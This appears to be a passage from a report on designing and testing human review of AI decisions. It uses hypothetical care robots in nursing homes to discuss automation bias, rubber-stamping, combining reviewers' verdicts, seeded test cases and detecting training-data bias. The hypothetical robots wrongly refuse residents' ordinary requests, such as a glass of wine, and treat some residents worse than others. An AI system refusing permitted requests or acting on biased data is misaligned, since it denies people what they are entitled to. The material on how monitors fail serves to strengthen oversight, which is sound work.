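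The experiment was small, and the participants had no patient to examine. Few real systems go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. In the last block, the sound and picture also came from different recordings, which may have confused people. But the same weakness appeared in the second study by Recchia and colleagues, where participants had far more time. Each of the 106 freelancers in that study worked on 48 questions. For each question, they gave an estimate, read an AI answer, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The AI answers were right 75% of the time. The freelancers' research made them more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Their final answers were about 74% accurate, no better than if they had accepted every AI answer without checking it.

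Ten other people researched the same questions without AI and averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who used AI. Ten people are too few to show that AI held the others back, but the result is a reason to have some reviewers work without it.

In both experiments people judged first and then revised their verdicts alone. An operator could remove the revision. The nurse sees the request, the chart and what the robot observed, and records what the robot should have done. The software then compares her verdict with the robot's decision. If they differ, she cannot change her verdict, and the case goes to a second nurse who has seen neither the verdict nor the decision. No experiment has tested this procedure. If the robots are more reliable than the nurses, it will produce many disputes in which the robot was right, so the second nurse is there to protect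 the robot's correct decisions as well as to catch its mistakes.

If the operator refers only refusals, every nurse knows that the robot refused, even if the screen doesn't show its decision. Recchia and colleagues warn that guessing a machine's answer may bias reviewers before they start. The operator could mix the refusals with granted requests from the random sample it already collects. Urgent cases may have to skip the blind step if there is no time to compare verdicts.

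### Whether reviewers should work together

Skitka's *Automation*, a report on research for NASA, describes a test of whether a second person acts as a safeguard. In a simulated cockpit, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. An automated monitor prompted them to respond to their gauges and map. The students knew that the monitor could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right. During the flights, the monitor failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

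On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Both errors are forms of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine or miss what it fails to flag. Pairs did not differ significantly from individuals on either measure.

Only the "pilot" in each pair could press the buttons, and the "co-pilot" also had a set of 75 multiplication problems to work on, so the two were not independent reviewers. The experiment is good evidence against having a busy colleague glance at the same screen, but it is weaker evidence about two nurses who each have to give a verdict.

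Skitka also tested some simple remedies. Telling people they must check each instruction had no significant effect, nor did adding the word "Verify" to the display. Explaining both kinds of error beforehand reduced the average number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but did not help them notice unannounced events. The explanation is worth including in reviewers' training, even though people who received it still followed more than two in five wrong instructions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier research, concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and teams as well as individuals, and that training cannot prevent it.

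People may also try less hard when others share the task, which psychologists call social loafing. In one experiment that Skitka cites, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. To discourage this, the operator should record a separate verdict and reason from each nurse before any of them can see the others'.

Discussion can still be useful afterwards. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides the closest evidence on group discussion of a moral decision. It reports a randomised trial in an American county's child protection service, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. A wrong decision can leave a child in danger or put a family through a needless investigation. One member looks up records while another writes shared notes, and the team discusses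 what to do. For randomly selected families, the teams could also consult an algorithm's score from 1 to 20 predicting the risk that the child would end up in foster care.

Children whose cases went to teams with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although those teams investigated no more families overall. The teams did not follow the score mechanically. Judging by their notes, they paid more attention to matters it didn't cover, such as family structure and recent changes in circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone.

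All the teams discussed their cases, with or without the score, so the trial cannot show that groups judge better than individuals. But it shows that a group can use a machine's advice well if its members have information the machine lacks. The kind of advice may matter too. A team that sees a score of 17 learns that a family's history is worrying but must still decide what to do, whereas a robot's refusal is already a decision.

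In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) compared how groups and individuals judged the risk that offenders would commit new crimes. Daish and colleagues cite this study as evidence that groups can reduce social bias, but note that a close-knit group may put agreement ahead of accuracy. For the care robots, it would make sense for the nurses to discuss only the cases on which their independent verdicts differ. They should begin by sharing what each of them knows about the case, so that in the wine example the cancelled sedative would come up before anyone had defended a verdict.

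### How to combine the verdicts

The earlier example had 1,000 refusals, 20 of them wrong. Here, each reviewer again stops 70% of the wrong refusals but also stops 10% of the right ones. If three reviewers judge independently, the results depend on how many of them it takes to stop a refusal.

| Who can stop a refusal | Wrong refusals stopped, out of 20 | Right refusals stopped, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
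| A single reviewer, working alone | 14 (70%) | 98 (10%) |
| All three together | 7 (34%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Any two of the three | 16 (78%) | 27 (3%) |
| Any one of the three | 19 (97%) | 266 (27%) |

If each reviewer has a hit rate of *h*, the share of wrong decisions that a majority of three stops is 3*h*²(1 − *h*) + *h*³. If any one reviewer can stop a decision, the share is 1 − (1 − *h*)³, because a wrong decision gets through only when all three miss it. Replacing *h* with each reviewer's false alarm rate gives the team's false alarm rate under each rule.

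A majority of three catches more wrong refusals than a single reviewer and overturns fewer right ones. Letting any one reviewer stop a refusal catches about four more wrong refusals than a majority does, but overturns about 240 more right ones. This is worthwhile only if letting a wrong refusal through does more than about 63 times as much harm as overturning a right one. The ratio is far lower for a refused glass of wine. It might be that high for a robot's decision to let a confused resident out in freezing weather, because she would only miss a walk if a reviewer stopped the decision by mistake, but she could die if the reviewers missed the error.

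The EU requires two people to confirm a face match before anyone acts on it, so either person can stop the decision. At the same error rates, two independent reviewers would block 91% of false matches and 19% of true ones.

Most cases don't need three verdicts. One nurse can judge each refusal blind, and the case goes further only if she disagrees with the robot. A second nurse then judges it, and a third breaks the tie if the second sides with the robot. For 1,000 refusals, this takes about 1,200 verdicts instead of 3,000. It overrides 13 of the 20 wrong refusals and only 19 of the 980 right ones. Compared with a single reviewer, that is about one fewer correct override and about 80 fewer mistaken ones. The weak point is the first nurse, because nobody else reviews the six wrong refusals she lets through.

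The second nurse should not be able to tell that a case is in dispute. If she receives only disputed cases, she will know that a colleague disagreed with the robot and may try to guess who was right. The operator can prevent this by adding some undisputed cases to her queue.

### When reviewers make the same mistake

These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently. Suppose all three miss the same 20% of wrong decisions, perhaps because they rely on the same outdated chart. Each still catches 70% overall, which means 87.5% of the remaining wrong decisions. If any one of them can stop a decision, the team now catches 80% of the wrong ones instead of 97%. Adding reviewers who rely on the same chart cannot raise that figure above 80%, because they would miss the same decisions.

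The majority rule loses much less in this example, falling from 78% to 77%, because it doesn't depend on a single reviewer noticing what the others missed. An operator that chooses the any-one rule for grave decisions accepts many false alarms, and shared errors can remove most of the benefit.

The machine's answer is one source of shared errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. When the suggestion is wrong, a vote among inexperienced readers would make matters worse, because if each of three readers has a 20% chance of being right, and they are otherwise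 independent, the majority is right only about 10% of the time.

Reviewers can also make the same mistake because they read the same incomplete log, follow a written standard that overlooks something, trained in the same place or heard a confident colleague speak first. These causes need different remedies. Blind, separate verdicts keep reviewers from being swayed by the robot's answer or a confident colleague. Reviewers with different backgrounds are less likely to share mistakes that come from their training. If the records are incomplete, the operator should give one reviewer another source of information. For example, while two nurses read the chart, the third could call the home and ask the resident's own nurse about the sedative.

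The operator can measure the problem by giving two reviewers the same past cases with known errors. If each reviewer misses 30% of the errors and their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same one about 9% of the time, or about 18 times in 200 cases. If they share the 20% blind spot, both will miss about 21%, or more than 40 in 200. The operator can also learn what the reviewers overlook from the cases they both miss.

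Using several AI models as extra reviewers is cheaper than hiring nurses, but it raises the same concern. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people with three AI advisers were more accurate than people with one on an income task (74% compared with 71%) and a dating task (68% compared with 64%). Five advisers gave no reliable improvement over one. One participant described changing any answer that all three AIs disagreed with. Models trained on similar data may well agree because they share a fault, so a nurse should give her own verdict before she sees theirs.

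### When to record a disagreement instead of voting

Voting can give a strange result even when every reviewer reasons well. Suppose the robot's refusal is justified only if the resident has already had two glasses and her doctor's limit of two is still in force. The first nurse accepts both points and upholds the refusal. The second thinks the limit is in force but the resident has had only one glass. The third thinks the resident has had two glasses but the limit has expired. Two of the three would therefore override the robot. Yet a majority also accepts each of the two points that together would justify the refusal. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox.

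These nurses disagree about things they can look up, so a better voting rule will not help them. The robot's log shows how many glasses it served, and the doctor can confirm the limit. When a verdict is split, the team should therefore first find out what the reviewers disagree about. If they disagree about a fact, someone should check it. If they disagree about what a rule means, the person responsible for the rule should clarify it, and the clarification should apply to later cases.

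The remaining disagreements are about values, and the written standard does not settle them. The resident still needs an answer this evening, so the team may have to vote. But hit rates and false alarm rates do not apply to such cases, and the vote shows only which view is more common on that panel.

A record of only the final verdicts does not show how divided the reviewers are. In the earlier example, panels of three nurses uphold the refusal of a second glass 78% of the time, but 63% of all panels split two to one. The first figure alone makes the practice look fairly settled. The people who maintain the standard also need the second, because it shows that the standard leaves the question open.

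The record should also show who dissented and why. On a panel of two nurses and one resident, the nurses can outvote the resident in every case about privacy. Each verdict may look reasonable, and only the dissents will show that the residents' view never prevails. One sentence from each dissenter is enough, such as "She asked for the fall to stay private and was in no danger." When the same objection recurs, the residents, families and staff who set the standard should decide whether it is right. The reviewers can then apply that decision without another vote.

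For serious decisions, a recorded objection may come too late. If two reviewers want to keep a resident from leaving the building and the third thinks she is competent to go, the majority should not simply close the case. Someone who knows her should talk to her that day, and the team should then reconsider its decision in light of what that person learns.

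## Rubber-stamping: causes, evidence and tests

Rubber-stamping is approval that a reviewer would have given whatever the machine had decided. A single approval can't reveal it, because a nurse who studies a robot's refusal and agrees with it leaves the same record as one who clicks "approve" without reading. A high approval rate can't reveal it either, because if the robots are right 98% of the time, a careful team will also approve nearly everything.

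Automation bias can lead to rubber-stamping. The two forms of automation bias are omission errors, when people miss a problem that the machine didn't flag, and commission errors, when they follow its wrong advice despite having better evidence available. But a nurse who doesn't trust the robot at all can also rubber-stamp its decisions, for example if she has ten minutes to review her last 40 cases.

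### Why people stop checking

When a machine is usually right, people learn that checking it rarely finds a mistake. In the weeks before the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016, the company's president tested the system and wrote in an email, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits". *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes the email and adds that the driver who died had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, people become complacent when other tasks compete with the automated one for their attention, and simple practice does not overcome this. A nurse who also has to answer the phone is therefore a poor choice of reviewer.

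Rare errors make it harder to stay alert. A nurse who reviews 75 refusals a shift sees about three wrong ones every two shifts if 2% are wrong. If one in 1,000 is wrong, she sees one about every 13 shifts, and nobody tells her when she misses it. Some reluctance to override the robot is sensible, because a vague suspicion is more likely to be mistaken when errors are rare. She should therefore want stronger evidence, but demanding it also lets more real errors through.

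Time quotas can produce rubber-stamping even when no machine is involved. Debby Day, a doctor who reviewed cases for the American health insurer Cigna for 15 years, decided whether to uphold denials that nurses had proposed. Rucker and Armstrong report in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* that the company tracked every minute its doctors spent on such decisions. Day said that Cigna expected some reviews to take as little as four minutes (Ethical Psychology, 2024) and that the fastest way to clear a case was essentially to rubber-stamp it (Newser). Cigna called Day a disgruntled former employee and said its policies did not encourage denials.

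In the same case, Managed Healthcare Executive reports that Day said review speed helped determine raises and bonuses, while Cigna said it did not use the scores to track individual doctors. If Day is right, taking longer over reviews could reduce a doctor's pay, while a wrong approval had consequences for the doctor only if somebody discovered it. In the nursing homes, a nurse's average handling time is available every evening, but a wrongly approved refusal may never be discovered.

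Finally, a reviewer may have only the information the machine supplies. Even with an hour instead of four minutes, she can't learn from the robot's log that the doctor cancelled a prescription by phone.

These causes need different remedies. A warning about automation bias won't help a nurse who approves refusals to meet a quota, and a longer time limit won't help one who has no access to the chart.

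### The flight experiment

Before testing pairs for NASA, Skitka used the same simulated cockpit to study how the automated monitor affects people working alone. Of the eighty students, half had the monitor and half had only the gauges and the map.

As in the later test, the aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave six wrong instructions, so it was 94% reliable on each type of error and 88% reliable overall.

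| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 | None given |
| Correct responses to the 88 other events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid noticed nearly all of the six unannounced events, so the events were not hard to see. Students with the aid missed two in five. Nearly a quarter of those with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen.

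Yet the aid improved the overall score because it helped with the 88 ordinary events. An organisation that looked only at total accuracy would conclude that the aid worked and might never notice the new errors. People using the aid scored almost exactly as well as the aid alone.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Telling nurses how often the robots are wrong may therefore change little. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds, which suggests that a reviewer should know that she is responsible for checking.

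The experiment shows that people can stop checking reliable evidence when a machine appears to check it for them. This applies to the factual side of a nurse's work, where reading a chart that shows a cancelled sedative is much like reading a gauge in its red zone. But no instrument can measure how much a resident's freedom should weigh against her safety. The students also had to react within ten seconds while steering, and they were working for course credit. A nurse who has four minutes for one case may check more thoroughly. On the other hand, the aid made 12 errors in 100 events, and a nurse whose robots err once in 1,000 cases has less reason to stay alert.

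### Reports of approvals in seconds

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's claims system let doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* cites the report's finding that doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

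One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month, according to a passage quoted in Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims*. Even if the doctor did nothing else for 22 eight-hour days, that would allow only about ten seconds per claim on average.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and it later denied that an algorithm rejected claims without review. If the reported figures are right, automation bias hardly matters here, because even a doctor with perfect judgement could not weigh the evidence for a medical denial in 1.2 seconds.

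The second case is Lavender, a system that the Israeli army allegedly used to mark suspected militants in Gaza as targets. The Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call described it in April 2024, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, and the main check was reportedly whether the target was a man, although the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants and said that its information systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify each target.

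The two accounts contradict each other, and nobody has published logs that could settle the matter. If the officers are right, the approvals were more than a formality, because checking the target's sex would stop some errors, though it would miss every case in which the system had picked the wrong man.

On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing 157 people, according to a UN mission. Bloomberg reported that Palantir's Maven targeting system had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). The Pentagon had not published its inquiry.

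凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) relays American media reports of some of what investigators found about the strike on an Iranian primary school. The site had once been military, but commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at the command in charge had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence.

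If these reports are accurate, staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the data were sound, which is an omission error. But the reports also describe old intelligence and disconnected databases, so it would be wrong to blame the strike on automation bias alone. Even before the inquiry appears, operators of care robots can learn from this by recording who checks that each fact behind a decision is current. Otherwise the nurse may assume that the robot checks, while the manufacturer assumes that the nurse does.

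### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

People do not always follow the machine's advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the child welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20. It labelled the riskiest cases "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate one of these.

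A technical fault sometimes made the software display the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared the ones staff had seen with the correct ones. The fault gave them a natural experiment that would have been unethical to set up deliberately.

Staff investigated 66% of the cases that the software labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They therefore resisted the wrong labels somewhat more often, even though resisting took extra effort. The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated cases with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

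After the software's introduction, staff investigated more of the high-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the overall share stayed at about 45%, so they had not simply ignored it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two likely reasons for the result. Staff had heard the call and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. Nobody knows whether people hired later would do as well. The software showed a score with no explanation. A list of the data behind the score might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded staff that they didn't need to open the records.

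The study has limits. It used past decisions, so it can't prove which feature of the hotline made the difference. Most wrong scores were close to the right ones. The "true" score is only the software's estimate from correct data, and a family with a low score may still need an investigation for reasons the score doesn't include. Staff still investigated more than half of the wrongly labelled cases, and the study can't show how many of those investigations were unnecessary.

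Still, the hotline differed from the reported Cigna process in ways an operator can copy. A nurse should have the resident's chart and a phone line to the home, and should judge some requests without seeing a robot's answer. Overriding the robot should take no more steps than agreeing with it.

### Whether oversight rules do harm

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring human review can make matters worse. Of the 41 policy documents Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and 7 demand that human involvement be "meaningful".

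Green finds none of these approaches adequate. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion often makes decisions worse, because people are bad at telling when a machine is wrong. American judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same risk score. No document in the survey precisely defines "meaningful" involvement. Most assume that reviewers need the authority to disagree, an understanding of the system and the habit of weighing all the evidence. Green argues that the first two have not improved decisions and that the third is extremely hard to achieve.

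Green thinks that ineffective oversight rules do harm, because they make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt and shift responsibility from the leaders who chose the system to the staff who operate it. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the state's highest court allowed judges to consult a risk score in sentencing provided they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out a dilemma in that reasoning. If a score may only accompany a sentence the judge would have reached anyway, it serves no purpose. If it is supposed to improve sentences, it has to change some of them, and then the judge's discretion no longer guarantees that the score did no harm.

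Green also argues that frequent overrides cannot make up for a bad system. If an agency trusts an algorithm so little that it wants staff to overrule it regularly, it should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), also warns that simply including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful outcomes, often because organisations implement the review badly or give people too little control. Green wants policymakers to stop relying on human oversight, but the EDPS concludes that organisations should structure it carefully.

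One of several replies to Green is that the evidence is more mixed than Green's argument suggests. Green mentions the Allegheny County study in half a sentence and sets it against research in which a machine's errors made experts less accurate. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* also notes cases in which operators caught a machine's mistakes. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight and says that how much it would help is an open question.

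An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, accepts that human oversight often fails but proposes randomised trials for each high-risk use, to find out whether people can correct the system's bad advice. If they can't prevent its biases, the piece argues, nobody should use the system in that form. This answers the charge that human review gives false security, since an organisation could no longer cite human review as a safeguard without showing that it works.

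A third reply is that people in the loop do more than correct errors. The research group AlgoSoc cites a 2023 paper by Crootof, Kaminski and Price that identifies eight roles for them, including limiting the damage when something goes wrong. A nurse who misses a robot's mistake may still be the person who comforts the resident and fixes the problem. This is a fair point, but an operator that has promised error correction should not use these other roles to excuse a poor test result.

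Green's argument is strong against untested oversight, but it doesn't rule out that a team could pass a good test. An operator that takes the argument seriously would let the robots make a type of decision only after the reviewers have shown that they catch enough errors, and would withdraw that permission if the reviewers' performance fell.

### Why the override rate proves little

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists with experiments. A checklist might cover whether the overseer has heard about automation bias and whether the system has a stop button. It is cheap, but an organisation can tick every box even if its reviewers catch no errors. An experiment measures whether reviewers detect errors, but it takes money and expertise, and someone has to decide how often to repeat it.

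The override rate seems to offer a cheap alternative. Some of the guidance that Green surveyed even warns that if people agree with an algorithm too often, regulators should treat its decisions as solely automated. But suppose that reviewers each judge the same 10,000 decisions, of which 100 are wrong:

| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong decisions caught | Right decisions overturned | Hit rate | False alarm rate | *d′* |
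|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks cases at random | 100 | 1 | 99 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Checks carefully | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0.3% | 3.3 |
| Suspects everything | 1,000 | 70 | 930 | 70% | 9.4% | 1.8 |

The random reviewer and the careful one both override 1% of decisions, so a manager who sees only that rate cannot tell them apart. If the manager demands more overrides, the random reviewer can override more decisions at random. Accuracy is no better a measure. A reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time, while the suspicious reviewer, who catches 70 errors, is right 90% of the time.

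*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) recommends signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's ability to recognise errors from her readiness to report them. The theory assumes that each case raises some degree of suspicion in her that the decision is wrong. Wrong decisions tend to raise more suspicion than right ones, but the two ranges overlap. Her sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average suspicion raised by wrong decisions and the average raised by right ones. Her threshold is how suspicious she must be before she overrides a decision.

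The formula is *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), where *H* is the hit rate and *F* the false alarm rate. The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 2% becomes about −2. For the random reviewer, both rates are 1% and *d′* is zero, which means she cannot tell wrong decisions from right ones. For the careful reviewer, *z*(70%) is 0.52 and *z*(0.3%) is −2.75, so *d′* is about 3.3.

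Separating a reviewer's sensitivity to errors from her willingness to override helps an operator choose a remedy. Suppose a nurse has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 2%, which gives a *d′* of 2.6. After her manager introduces a quota, she overrides only when an error is glaring, and her false alarm rate drops to 0.1%. If her sensitivity stays the same, her hit rate falls to about 30%. More training in spotting errors would not address the cause, because she hasn't lost any skill. The manager should remove the quota. If *d′* is low, she needs better information or more practice.

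A machine's recommendation can move the threshold too. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some had no AI, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could use the AI to explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was there, while those who only explored the evidence kept roughly the same threshold as people without AI. Greater knowledge of the task improved people's sensitivity but did not prevent this shift in their threshold.

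Word puzzles are very different from nursing, but if a similar shift happened in the homes, nurses would accept weaker evidence that a resident is confused once a robot had said so, and the overall accuracy figures might not show it.

### Seeded cases

To calculate a hit rate, the operator has to know which decisions were wrong, and in ordinary work it doesn't. It can solve this by placing seeded cases, which are test cases with known faults, among the real ones without announcing them. Airport security software does the same when it inserts an image of a weapon into the X-ray of a passenger's bag.

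To make a seeded case, the operator could take an old refusal that was correct and change the chart to show that the doctor cancelled the sedative a week earlier. Two people who don't work at the review desk should confirm that the refusal is now wrong and that a reviewer could tell this from the material she has. The software then puts the case in her queue and keeps her verdict from reaching a real robot. Nurses should know that the operator uses seeded cases, but not which ones they are.

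*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in tests where job candidates may use AI. A candidate can paste the question into the AI and hand in its answer. The paper calls the success rate of the best such shortcut the "AI floor" and recommends measuring it before using a question. For refusals, the obvious shortcut is to approve everything. It scores 98% on ordinary cases and zero on seeded ones, which is why seeded cases are useful.

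Reviewers can find other shortcuts. If most seeds involve a cancelled sedative, a nurse can pass the test by overriding every refusal that mentions one. The operator should therefore add correct refusals that look like the seeds and count how many the nurse overturns. It should also replace seeds regularly, because reviewers will talk about them with each other.

Using more seeds gives a more precise estimate of the hit rate. If a team catches 40 out of 50, its measured hit rate is 80%, and the usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval, *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a range of roughly 69% to 91%. With 200 seeds and the same hit rate, the range narrows to roughly 74% to 86%. If one nurse catches 40 of 50 seeds and another catches 35 of 50, the difference is probably due to luck.

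Measuring the false alarm rate takes an even larger sample because false alarms are rarer. If a nurse overturns none of 50 correct decisions, her false alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. Even a 2% rate can mean that reviewers overturn more right refusals than wrong ones, as in the earlier example. If a reviewer catches every seed, *z*(100%) is infinite, so analysts usually add half a case to the number caught and one to the total before calculating *d′*.

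The fleet's team has 400 reviewers on duty, each judging 75 cases a shift, which makes 30,000 verdicts a day. If 1% of the cases are seeds, the operator gets 300 results a day for the whole team, but needs about three months to collect 50 for one full-time nurse. A higher share would be faster, but it would make errors more common than in normal work and might keep nurses more alert than usual. The operator should use the daily figures to judge the team, and wait for more results before judging individual nurses.

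Seeded errors test only whether a team catches the kinds of faults that somebody thought to include. A team may catch every seeded case of a cancelled sedative and still overlook a sleeping roommate when a robot opens the curtains. The best source of new seeds is therefore real errors found through random samples and complaints.

Time per case is easy to record and can flag approvals made too quickly. If a nurse needs at least 30 seconds to read a refusal and the chart, a nurse who approves after five seconds has not checked the case. But a long review is weak evidence of an accurate decision. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those given one, and were no more accurate. The log should therefore also record whether the nurse opened the chart or called the home.

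### Seeds for disputed values

A cancelled sedative makes a good seed because everyone can agree that the refusal is wrong. A seed about whether a competent woman should have a third glass of wine is harder to build. Langer, Baum and Schlicker's approach also covers unfair decisions, but they stress that someone must first choose a standard of fairness. The same verdict may count as a hit under one standard and a false alarm under another, so the operator should report the standard with the hit rate.

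Some seeds can avoid the dispute because no reasonable standard permits the robot's decision. Examples include the earlier case of the rude man left on the floor, a robot that tells a roommate about a resident's diagnosis, and one that refuses to call a woman's daughter because the calls take too long. A team that approves such decisions has a serious problem, but stopping them is weak evidence of good review because they are easy to catch.

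Pairs of cases can test harder judgements without anyone having to decide which verdict is right. The two cases in a pair differ only in a detail that should make no moral difference, such as whether the resident who wants to go into the garden is Mr Keller or Mrs Keller, so both should get the same verdict. Different nurses see the two cases, or the same nurse sees them several weeks apart.

People also contradict themselves on identical cases, so the operator needs some exact repeats for comparison. Suppose verdicts differ in 36 of 200 Keller pairs and in 20 of 200 exact repeats. Inconsistency alone could explain more than half of the differences between the Keller pairs. But if Mrs Keller fares worse in 30 of the 36, her sex is almost certainly influencing the verdicts. The operator has to vary a detail that should not affect the decision. A resident's sex should not matter at the garden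 door, but a doctor might consider it when setting a limit on alcohol.

A nurse who approves everything would pass this test because she treats Mr and Mrs Keller alike, so the operator should also include pairs in which a relevant detail changes. If, under the written standard, a competent resident's choice prevails unless serious harm is likely, the verdict should change when the weather turns from mild to freezing and the resident has no coat.

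The operator can also test for rubber-stamping by showing reviewers past requests and telling them, at random, either that the robot refused or that it complied. Suppose they approve 95% of the refusals and 90% of the decisions to comply. They would then reject a refusal for 5% of requests and a decision to comply for 10%, so they would approve either decision for at least 85%. If the people who maintain the standard find that both decisions are acceptable for only 20% of requests, then reviewers would approve a wrong decision for at least 65%.

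## Using reviewers' corrections to find bias in training data

A nurse who overrides a robot's refusal helps one resident. The operator of the invented fleet can also pool thousands of overrides to check whether the robots treat some residents worse than others. One possible cause of unequal treatment is training data bias, a skew in the examples a system learned from that makes it treat some groups worse. For instance, if nearly all the requests in the training data came from people who speak the majority language, the robots may misunderstand other residents and refuse them too often.

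### Why one reviewer rarely notices

Suppose reviewers reverse 4% of the robots' refusals for residents who speak the majority language and 9% for everyone else. A nurse judges 75 refusals in a shift, 60 for majority-language speakers and 15 for others. On average she reverses about two in the first group and about one in the second, so she may think the robots treat majority-language speakers worse. She would have to keep count, and it would take her 67 shifts to see 1,000 refusals for the smaller group.

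People spot patterns of bias more easily when they see the figures together. The University of Michigan's *Women acknowledge presence of workplace discrimination; rarely believe it applies to them* describes studies in which students received pay and performance data for an imaginary company with sex discrimination in all ten departments. Students who saw the data in one large table were much more likely to spot it than those who saw one department at a time.

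The way an operator presents pooled figures can also affect whether a manager notices bias. Hsee and Li (2022), in *A framing effect in the judgment of discrimination*, found that people's judgements depend on whether they see whom a decision-maker accepted or whom it rejected. People expect equal numbers among the cases they see and overlook what they could infer about the others. For example, reviewers might check 1,000 refusals for each language group, upholding 1,870 in total and overriding 130. Residents who speak other languages might account for 49% of the upheld refusals, which looks balanced on its own, but 69% of the overrides. The manager should therefore see both percentages, along with the totals.

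### What to record

For each override, the log should record the kind of fault, the type of request, the home, the reviewer and her reason in her own words. Her wording can point to a flaw in the training data. "The robot misheard her" suggests that the robots learned from too few speakers like the woman it misheard, while "he wasn't being aggressive" suggests that someone labelled similar behaviour as aggressive.

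The operator also needs to know which group each resident belongs to, although reviewers often should not. Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, stopped asking new job seekers for their gender in 2021 and hid names and photos from its recruiters. For *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), Kaya and Bogers checked the company's recruiting for gender bias and had to infer many people's gender from their first names. That worked well, but a first name is a poor guide to the language someone speaks. The operator should keep group details in a separate file that analysts can link to the log and reviewers cannot open.

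### Testing whether the difference is chance

Suppose the log shows that reviewers reversed 40 of 1,000 refusals for majority-language speakers and 90 of 1,000 for other residents. If the robots and reviewers treated both groups alike, the best estimate of the shared override rate would be 130 out of 2,000, or 6.5%. The standard test divides the observed difference by the difference that chance would typically produce:

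*z* = (0.09 − 0.04) / √(0.065 × 0.935 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 4.5

Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, less than once in 100,000 tries. The 95% confidence interval for the gap is about 3 to 7 percentage points.

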